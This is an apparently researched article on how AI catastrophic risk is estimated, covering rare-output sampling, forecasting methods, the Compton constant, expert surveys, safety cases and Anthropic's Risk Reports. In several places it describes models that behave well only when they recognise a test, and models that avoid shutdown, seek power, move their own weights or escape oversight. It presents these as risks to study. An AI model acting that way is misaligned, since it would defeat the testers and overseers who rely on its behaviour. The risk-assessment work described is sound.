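The researchers tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely reply to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 replies to each. Importance sampling matched the estimates from this kind of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. 500 ordinary trials with no harmful answers would only put the rate below about 0.6%.

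The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to innocent questions. These behaviours are closer to the model's own conduct, though still far from a catastrophe. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model, which can make mistakes, to judge the answers. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering, but frontier developers now use models that do, and that carry out long tasks.

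### Estimating risk from the model's internals

Importance sampling still has to find some examples of failure. The Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, is looking for methods that need none. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a model *M*, a range of inputs *D*, and a *catastrophe detector* *C*, which gives 1 if an action would be catastrophic and 0 if not. The aim is to estimate

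P(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1), where *x* is an input drawn at random from *D*

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called *activations*, into another. The proposed method describes the whole spread of activations at one layer, rather than following individual inputs. It then calculates the spread this produces at the next layer, and continues until it reaches the detector's output.

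For example, suppose the detector responds only when 20 internal features are all extreme at once, and each is extreme 1 time in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a response is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But the features may not be independent, and the same problem arises when multiplying the probabilities of the steps of an attack. If one cause makes all 20 features extreme together, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100.

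The Alignment Research Center gives its own example of this weakness. A network computes a complicated yes-or-no answer in one layer, computes it again in the next, and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. An estimate made layer by layer doesn't retain how the first answer was computed, so it puts the chance of a match at 50%, as if the answers were two separate coin tosses.

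Wu and Hilton, who work at the centre, tested early versions of the idea on language models with one, two or four layers. They fed in eight kinds of random text and estimated how often each model would choose a particular rare *token* (a word or part of a word) as the next one. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and they measured them using more than four billion runs for each kind of text. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

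Wu and Hilton's better internals-based method splits each recorded set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into more than four billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. The method performed better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. They still prefer to develop methods based on internals, because some failures are too hard to find by searching. Their example is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, although anyone can calculate how likely that output is by treating the function as random.

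Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same test models and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while splitting and recombining activations gave estimates that were too high. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, much as a 1 in a billion event could consist of nine successive steps with a 1 in 10 chance each. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. It did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the method with the upward bias did best when underestimates counted much more. Parulekar and Liu suggest that the method with the upward bias may therefore be preferable for audits of catastrophic risk. Their results also suggest that a risk team should not treat an estimate of zero as evidence of safety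 until it knows how the method behaves when failures are very rare.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of rare outputs from simple neural networks without running the networks on any inputs. Using about as much computation as 5,700 ordinary runs, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. A random sample of 5,700 runs would nearly always have contained no such outputs. But these networks were untrained, with random weights. Extending the method to trained networks is an open problem, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledged in an earlier proposal that treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate of catastrophic behaviour.

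If researchers solve that problem, the method could be most useful for testing models that can recognise tests. A harmful model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will occasionally mistake a test for real use. Its estimated chance of catastrophic behaviour should therefore be higher than a harmless model's, even if no tester ever sees it misbehave. The method would estimate the left-hand column of the table above, and a rough figure would be enough to tell the two kinds of model apart.

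This depends on a reliable catastrophe detector, which the Alignment Research Center says it does not know how to build. The estimate leaves out any kind of catastrophe that the detector has no chance of recognising. It also covers only the inputs in *D*, so it misses a model that would cause a catastrophe only in a situation the testers had not thought to include.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

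In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a pass or fail result, because a query that produced a safe reply may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an unsafe one. Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the researchers forecast how high these will be.

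Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. The forecast uses *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a common class of distributions, it implies that at large *n*

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *c* × *n*⁻ᵏ

where *c* and *k* are constants that the researchers fit to the ten worst queries in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then reduces −log *Q* by the same proportion.

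Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in a million chance of causing a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If *Q* is that chance, −log *Q* in base 10 falls from 6 to 5, so each further tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies it by five-sixths.

| Number of queries | −log *Q* | Chance of failure from the worst query (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
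| 1,000 (measured) | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.17 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.47 | about 1 in 3,000 |

The chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment also depends on the milder queries, because their small risks add up. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous.

The main experiments used an AI model to write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When a test of 900 queries was used to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, the average error was larger, at about a factor of 50. Underestimates are the worse error in a safety estimate, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a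 curve to all the queries instead of the worst few.

A second set of experiments tested the model's own choices. The researchers had an AI model write 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant. They then gave the model under test multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown, or moving its own weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error rose to 14 points for questions on which no instructions in the small test had pushed that probability above 50%. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, because the test has not yet revealed a problem.

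Angell and colleagues later combined this kind of forecast with importance sampling. They used 30% of about 7,700 reworded queries to predict the worst results among the rest, and the predictions were fairly accurate.

Both studies assume that deployment queries come from the same mix as test queries. Jones and colleagues also tested deployments no more than 1,000 times larger than their tests, while a widely used model answers billions of queries. The method extends a smooth curve, so it would probably miss a failure with a single rare trigger if similar queries caused no trouble. The whole curve will also be too low if the model behaves well whenever a query looks like a test.

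### From a rare output to a catastrophe

All these methods estimate how often a model produces something that testers can define in advance, such as a particular token, a harmful answer or a choice in a quiz. To cause a catastrophe through its own behaviour, a model would probably have to carry out a long series of actions while people and other safeguards failed to stop it. Testing more queries would not show what fraction of failures lead to disaster. If a deployment has 300,000 failures, the expected number of disasters is 0.3 if one failure in a million leads to disaster, but 0.0003 if one in a billion does.

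To bridge this gap, current assessments, including METR's Frontier Risk Report, consider three things. *Capability* is whether the model could cause the harm if it tried. *Propensity* is whether it would try. *Opportunity* is whether its access and the safeguards around it would let it succeed. In symbols, with each probability taking account of the ones before it:

P(harm) = P(capable) × P(tries, if capable) × P(succeeds, if capable and trying)

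If any one of these is close to zero, so is the risk. For a weak model, lack of capability may be enough to argue that it is safe. As models improve, the argument has to rest more on propensity and opportunity. Opportunity is the easiest for a company to control, because the company decides which systems and permissions a model gets. Evidence about propensity comes from the tests described above and from records of real use, and it is the evidence most affected by models recognising that they are being tested.

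Multiplying the three figures can give a false sense of safety. Suppose a risk team puts each at 10% and gets a total risk of 0.1%. All three judgements rely partly on the same tests. Say there is a 5% chance that the tests are misleading and each figure is really 80%, and a 95% chance that they are sound and each figure is about 6.3%. Each figure still averages 10%, but the total risk is

0.95 × 0.063³ + 0.05 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.026

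This is 2.6%, 26 times the team's answer, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the tests are misleading. The three figures may also be linked in other ways. A more capable model may be better at recognising tests, which makes the evidence about its propensity less reliable. It is also more useful, so the company has more reason to give it wide access.

The figures may not be comparable. Propensity is often a rate per occasion. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a model with 10,000 independent occasions to misbehave in a month has about a 63% chance of trying at least once. The average rate can also mislead if the model would misbehave only in unusual situations with severe consequences. These problems are harder to spot when a company's risk report gives the judgements in words, because multiplying "low" by "low" gives no definite value.

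A better approach is to estimate the risk separately for sound tests and for misleading tests, then weight the two results by how likely each case is. An auditor can ask to see both estimates. In the example, the risk is 51% if the tests are misleading, so the board would learn that the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the chance of misleading tests is really only 5%.

### The Compton constant

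Some researchers want to estimate the risk from AI systems far more capable than any that exist. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the physicist Max Tegmark and his co-authors, proposes a measure called the *Compton constant*, the probability that a superintelligent system will escape human control. The name comes from a story about the physicist Arthur Compton, which the paper calls apocryphal. In the story, Compton supported the first nuclear test, in July 1945, because he and his colleagues had estimated the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000.

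The paper's estimates come from a model of *scalable oversight*, in which weaker AI systems help people supervise stronger ones. The model treats oversight as a contest between the supervisor and the system it supervises. Each side has a skill rating like a chess player's, and the gap between the ratings determines the probability that the supervisor wins.

News reports in 2025 put Tegmark's own estimate of the Compton constant at 90%. Broadly, a figure that high follows if the supervised system is much more capable than its supervisors and works against them, if contests between existing models are a good guide to superintelligence, and if this kind of oversight is the main means of controlling the system.

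The size of the skill gap matters a great deal. On the standard chess scale, the weaker side's expected score in a single contest is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The supervisor has about a 76% chance of failing when the gap is 200 points, 91% when it is 400, and 99% when it is 800. The calculation is more complicated for a chain of several supervisors, but it still requires assuming a gap, because nobody can measure the gap for a system that does not exist yet.

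The assumption that the system works against its supervisors can also be challenged, because it sets propensity, the probability that the system will try to do so, at 100%. If a superintelligent system had only a 10% chance of trying to escape, and a 90% chance of succeeding if it tried, the total risk would be 9%. That would still be enormous, but a 9% risk would support different arguments about what to do than a 90% risk.

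Companies also may not be using the method of oversight that the model describes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. The risk could be higher than the model implies if companies have nothing as good, or lower if they rely on other protections, such as limits on what AI agents can do while they run.

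The comparison with Compton also makes the AI estimate look better founded than it is. Physicists could base their calculation on known properties of atomic nuclei, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how a superintelligent system would behave. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* treats the model's output as an estimate of the Compton constant only once researchers have evaluated it in more realistic settings. Until then, the 90% figure is best read as the result of a particular set of assumptions. The figure also applies to superintelligence, so a risk team could not use it as the probability of catastrophe from a half-trained model at a checkpoint.

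The constant covers only one instance of oversight, and the risk accumulates with each further one. If the risk of losing control is 1% each time, the chance of keeping control through 100 independent instances is 37%. Tegmark and his co-authors therefore also want to know how often the risk recurs, a frequency that better policy and system design might reduce.

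## How far can the probabilities be trusted?

Published estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe range from well below 1% to almost 100%. Some of this spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because people are estimating different events over different periods.

### What the published figures measure

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk, run from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. They then saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and could revise their own in two further rounds. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

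The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments kept to existing practice. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, and the estimates for all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, the experts used the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a purely financial disaster would count. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* nevertheless opened with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions". Readers also can't add up the 24 figures to get an overall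 risk. Eighteen risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent, but the categories overlap, and the researchers did not ask for a combined probability.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with strong records of predicting world events) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave far lower chances of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and those chances depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

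Some of the probabilities are personal estimates. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused leading developers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is not a defined event and has no date. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, but in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* he describes such numbers as gut feeling.

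| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' experts (average) | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or equivalent, from dangerous capabilities | To late 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (median) | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To end of 2050 | 62% |
| The same, if AI progress is slow | Death of over 10% of humanity | To 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
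| The same, if AI progress is rapid | Death of over 10% of humanity | To 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |

The estimates use different statistics as well as describing different events. If 80 experts say 1% and 20 say 50%, the average is 10.8% and the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues report averages, and their experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, where the choice between average and median matters most. Their panel may also have been unusually worried, because only a fifth of the 826 people whose invitations they could track completed the survey, and some other participants had put themselves forward. The researchers describe the figures as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

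Estimates of two different events can still conflict if one event includes the other. Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction by 2036 implies at least a 10% chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050. The institute's median expert gave that only 5%, even assuming rapid progress. The two therefore disagree by at least a factor of two, and differences in definition can't explain the gap.

In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, the institute had 169 specialists and superforecasters estimate, among other things, the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters (AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*). The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential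 risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

### What a clean record can show

People usually decide which forecasters to trust by looking at their records. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Someone who forecasts rain every day can check this within a year, but a risk team can't check its forecasts of catastrophes this way because catastrophes are too rare.

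Suppose the team estimates the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% per checkpoint, while a critic estimates it at 1%. By the same arithmetic as for clean tests, the company would need about 3 ÷ 0.01, or 300, checkpoints without a catastrophe to reject the critic's figure at the 95% level. At 12 checkpoints a year, that would take 25 years. Rejecting a risk of 0.1% would take about 3,000 checkpoints, or 250 years.

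Five developers could pool their records and reach 300 checkpoints in five years. But the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, and the models of the fifth year would have little in common with those of the first. A shorter record is only weak evidence. The chance of 60 clean checkpoints in a row would be 94% if the risk per checkpoint were 0.1%, and 55% if it were 1%. After such a record, directors who initially thought the two risks equally likely should still give a 37% chance to the risk being 1%.

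In an essay for AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters could not prove themselves on other rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives an event's true probability, and a second who does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different events. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare risks.

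This result depends on the two people forecasting different events. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the rare events, and the number needed falls to roughly 100,000. It falls to about 1,000 if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. An organisation could collect that many given enough time. The harder problem is that it would still have to assume that someone who is good at forecasting coups and bank failures is also good at forecasting AI catastrophes.

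Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate. A developer's risk team is more likely to feel pressure to give a lower one, because a low estimate lets the work continue.

### Scoring near misses and intermediate steps

Although a risk team cannot score its forecast of a catastrophe, it can score forecasts of the steps that might lead to one. At each checkpoint, it could write down 20 predictions that can be checked by the next, such as how the model will do on a harder hacking test or how long outside testers will need to get past the model's refusals. With 12 checkpoints a year, that makes 240 scored forecasts. Suppose 100 of them gave a 10% chance and 20 of those events happened. If the events were independent, a calibrated team would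 see 20 or more only about 0.2% of the time, so one year is long enough to expose serious overconfidence.

Near misses offer a more direct check on the risk model. If the model implies two serious near misses a year and staff record eight, something in the model is probably wrong, because the chance of seeing eight or more would be only about 0.1% if it were right. The team has to define a near miss in advance, since better monitoring will find more of them even if the danger has not changed. A company that punishes managers for a high count will soon receive fewer reports. Near-miss counts also don't test the model's estimate of how often a near miss leads to a catastrophe.

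The 2022 tournament is the best available test of whether skill on short-term questions helps to identify the right long-term estimate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions have known answers. Forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters gave the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave it 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%.

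Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the correlation between a person's short-term accuracy and their view of long-term risk was close to zero. The data therefore do not support the conclusion that the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk were also right. The institute hopes to learn more in 2030, when further questions resolve.

The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so a risk team has reason to combine several separate estimates. But individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. An auditor should compare the team's score with those rules, because a good score may just mean that the questions were easy.

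Scoring each step separately also catches errors that cancel out. Forecasters have underestimated models' test results but, in the laboratory trial of novices working with viruses, greatly overestimated what people could do with the models. A risk team that made both mistakes could reach a sensible total by luck, and correcting only one of them would make the total wrong.

Skill at forecasting test results is also a poorer guide to real use when models recognise that they are being tested. This has become more common, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

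### When the argument itself is wrong

Every calculated probability depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a risk at one in a billion has really estimated the risk on the condition that its own reasoning is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

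Suppose a calculation gives a risk of one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the calculation is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1%. Then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The total probability is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure of one in a million, and 99% of it comes from the chance that the calculation is flawed. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a billion would barely change the total. If the calculation had given 10%, the chance of a flaw would hardly have mattered. The correction matters for very low estimates, and it nearly always raises them, because almost any alternative figure is higher.

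A 1% chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible errors into three kinds: a wrong background theory, a model that leaves out something important, and a mistake in the calculation. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test made the second kind of error. They understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

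In one of their examples, the designers of a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State wanted to rule out a reaction that would destroy the Earth. An influential analysis with about 30 steps put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

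Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark, who later proposed the Compton constant, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the physicists' reasoning. They had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety. But even if such disasters were common, everyone able to study the question would live on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this bias and still found a negligible risk. The same bias affects a clean record of checkpoints when the catastrophe is extinction.

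### How much confidence a safety case needs

A safety case for an AI model is an argument of this kind, so a reader needs to know how likely it is to be wrong as well as what it concludes. Suppose a developer's safety case puts the risk from continued training at 0.05%, and the board's limit is 0.1%. The reviewers are 95% confident in the argument and think that the risk would be 5% if it failed. The total is then

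0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.3%

That is three times the 0.1% limit. To get below the limit, the reviewers would need to be about 99% confident. Claiming 99% confidence means expecting at most one failure among 100 arguments of similar quality, and nobody has 100 AI safety cases with known outcomes.

The least certain figure is the risk if the argument fails, and the disagreements in the surveys apply to it. Suppose two directors read the same safety case and both think it has a 1% chance of being flawed. One believes that an AI model without a sound safety case carries a 0.01% risk, and the other believes 10%. The possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the first director's estimate and one in a thousand to the second's. If the limit is one in 10,000, only the first can conclude that the model meets it, even though they agree about the quality of the safety case.

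A risk team can narrow this gap by listing the main ways the argument could fail and estimating the risk in each case. If the evidence that the model is well behaved is wrong, the containment may still hold, so the risk rises to an intermediate level. If the monitoring and the containment rely on the same faulty software, the risk may rise much further.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. Ord and colleagues praise an analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a larger accelerator near Geneva, that gives three successive reasons why black holes would not destroy the Earth. Each reason matters only if the one before it fails. Two independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of being flawed would both fail only 1% of the time. But if half of that 10% comes from a shared cause, such as tests that the model can distinguish from real use, both fail more than 5% of the time.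 Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having a "red" team argue that the danger is real while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively.

### A historical test from nuclear power

Half a century ago, nuclear engineers also had to estimate the chance of accidents that had rarely or never happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team used event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

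In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method and wanted regulators to use it more widely. But the group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in them. The group also thought the summary misrepresented the study. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

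Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 2.5%. At 1 in 1,000, it was 39%, about 16 times as high. The accident is therefore evidence against the lower rate, though a single accident cannot establish the true one.

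The study was more successful at identifying weak points. It had drawn attention to small coolant leaks and operator mistakes, both of which played a part at Three Mile Island. An AI risk model may likewise be better at showing which step needs more protection than at estimating the overall probability. That estimate probably deserves less confidence than Rasmussen's, because his team had failure records for pumps and valves, while an AI risk team has very little data on how often an AI system tries to escape oversight.

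### The dispute over numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor would go further and keep probabilities of existential risk out of public policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events (a *reference class*), as a car insurer does, but no past events are similar enough to AI extinction. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

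On this view, the number creates false precision. Experts express a vague fear as a percentage, and policymakers take from it the same vague fear, now with an authority it did not have before. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. Psychological research supports part of this worry. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites several studies in which people overestimated the chance of rare events and avoided answers close to 0 or 1.

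Teams can also manipulate the estimates. If a risk model has many uncertain inputs, a team that wants to get below a strict limit could halve the result by making small changes to five of them, each easy to defend.

These objections are stronger against some estimates than others. An estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rests almost entirely on judgement, while an estimate of the chance that a model will help someone carry out a known type of cyberattack within a year can also draw on incident records and tests. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting AI milestones, and they accept that forecasts of existential risk may help companies with their own decisions. They object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of such forecasts.

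The dispute is therefore partly about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want restrictions, so an unreliable estimate counts against restricting AI, whereas a safety case places it on the developer, so such an estimate counts against proceeding. Uncertainty alone supports neither side, since someone who distrusts an estimate of 10% has no better reason to trust one of 0.01%.

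A company at a checkpoint cannot wait until the figures are reliable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are unavoidable in risk management whenever someone has to choose, and doing nothing is itself a choice. Writing down a figure exposes assumptions, because a colleague can ask why the team put the chance of misleading tests at 5% and what would follow from 20%. It also makes changes visible, whereas a risk rated "low" at two successive checkpoints could have grown tenfold between them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) could report that its panel expected more impact from AI than it had nine months earlier because the panel had given figures both times.

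Words for probability are ambiguous. In 1961 American military planners told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success, by which they meant odds of about three to one against. The invasion failed. One of the planners, General David Gray, came to believe that his imprecise language had contributed to the blunder, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*.

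Geopolitical forecasting tournaments, such as the one examined in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), also provide statistical evidence for using numbers. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasts became less accurate when people used phrases or scales with too few categories, which lost information, particularly from the best forecasters. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman said that precision helped especially with very rare events, such as mass atrocities. But those forecasters were answering questions whose outcomes became known, and many had practised with feedback. The result supports distinguishing 1% from 5% where evidence exists, but it does not show that anyone can tell one in 100,000 from one in a million for an AI catastrophe.

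### What to put before the board

Whether training continues can depend on the form of the estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the board's limit is a risk of 0.1%. The risk team thinks there is a 60% chance that continuing to train the half-trained model carries a risk of 0.01%, a 30% chance that the risk is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is 1%.

| How the team reports its estimate | What the board sees | Result against the limit |
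|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, using the median | 0.01% | Well below |
| Point estimate, using the average | 0.136% | Above |
| Range covering the middle 90% | 0.01% to 1% | On both sides |
| 95% upper bound | 1% | Ten times too high |
| Verbal rating | "Low" | Unclear |

The average is the right point estimate for a single decision, because it is the team's probability that a catastrophe will follow. The median leaves out the bad case that produces most of the danger. The average is also the right figure for adding up risk over many decisions.

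The range shows how much the board could gain by waiting. Suppose another month of tests would reveal which of the three cases is true. The board could then continue in the first two cases and stop in the third, which would cut the overall risk from 0.136% to 0.036%. If the team had been certain that the risk was 0.136%, the tests would not have changed the board's decision. Given the experience of the *Reactor Safety Study*, though, an auditor should suspect that any such range is too narrow.

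An upper bound on risk suits a company that has to prove its model safe, because weak evidence produces a high bound and the company can lower the bound only by learning more. But two models with the same bound may carry very different risks, just as two models may when tests find no problems in either. The bound also holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the team should report the bound together with the chance that the argument is flawed.

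Several developers use verbal ratings, which are quick and can avoid false precision when the evidence doesn't support a more exact estimate. They work better if the company defines them, for instance by using "low" only for a risk below 0.1% before the next checkpoint. Words are also the best way to describe the evidence behind an estimate, because a board should treat an estimate of 0.1% differently if it is based on thousands of recorded attacks than if one expert reached it after an afternoon of thought.

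Whichever form the board prefers, it should choose before it sees the estimate. In the example, the team could cut its headline figure from 0.136% to 0.01% by switching from the average to the median, without changing any of its judgements about the risk.

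## How do AI companies assess catastrophic risk today?

Anthropic has published more than other frontier developers about how it judges catastrophic risk. Its staff write a long argument, rate the overall risk as "low" or "very low" rather than giving a probability, and send the result to two executives, who decide what to do. The other developers differ mainly in who may challenge or reverse management's decision.

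### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic sets out its rules on catastrophic risk in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July 2026. The company uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and sets no minimum number of deaths.

Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company had released as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, if those models pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

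For each threat, the report presents evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, describes the safeguards, and assesses the remaining risk. Anthropic calls this "absolute" risk. The term covers only the risk from Anthropic's own models, not the total risk from all causes, and Anthropic does not discount it because other companies' models might enable the same harm. The report then rates the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

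Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release or use one to decide whether to proceed at a checkpoint. If it starts using a risky model internally between two reports, it assesses in the next one whether that decision was reasonable. It must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. For the half-trained model, both the report and the analysis could come after the company had decided to continue. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August describes a separate review before internal deployment.

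Anthropic's in-house experts draft each report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the *Responsible Scaling Officer*, who is in charge of the policy, receive the report and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead. Afterwards they send everything to the board and to the *Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

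*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run, shows how a company's staff can challenge its risk assessment. It names the two colleagues who reviewed it, and Anthropic published their review together with one by METR. According to Anthropic (2025), its Stress-Testing Team saw every passage left out of the public version and commented on whether the cuts were appropriate. Anthropic's current policy requires it to collect internal criticism and pass it to the decision-makers, but does not require it to publish that criticism.

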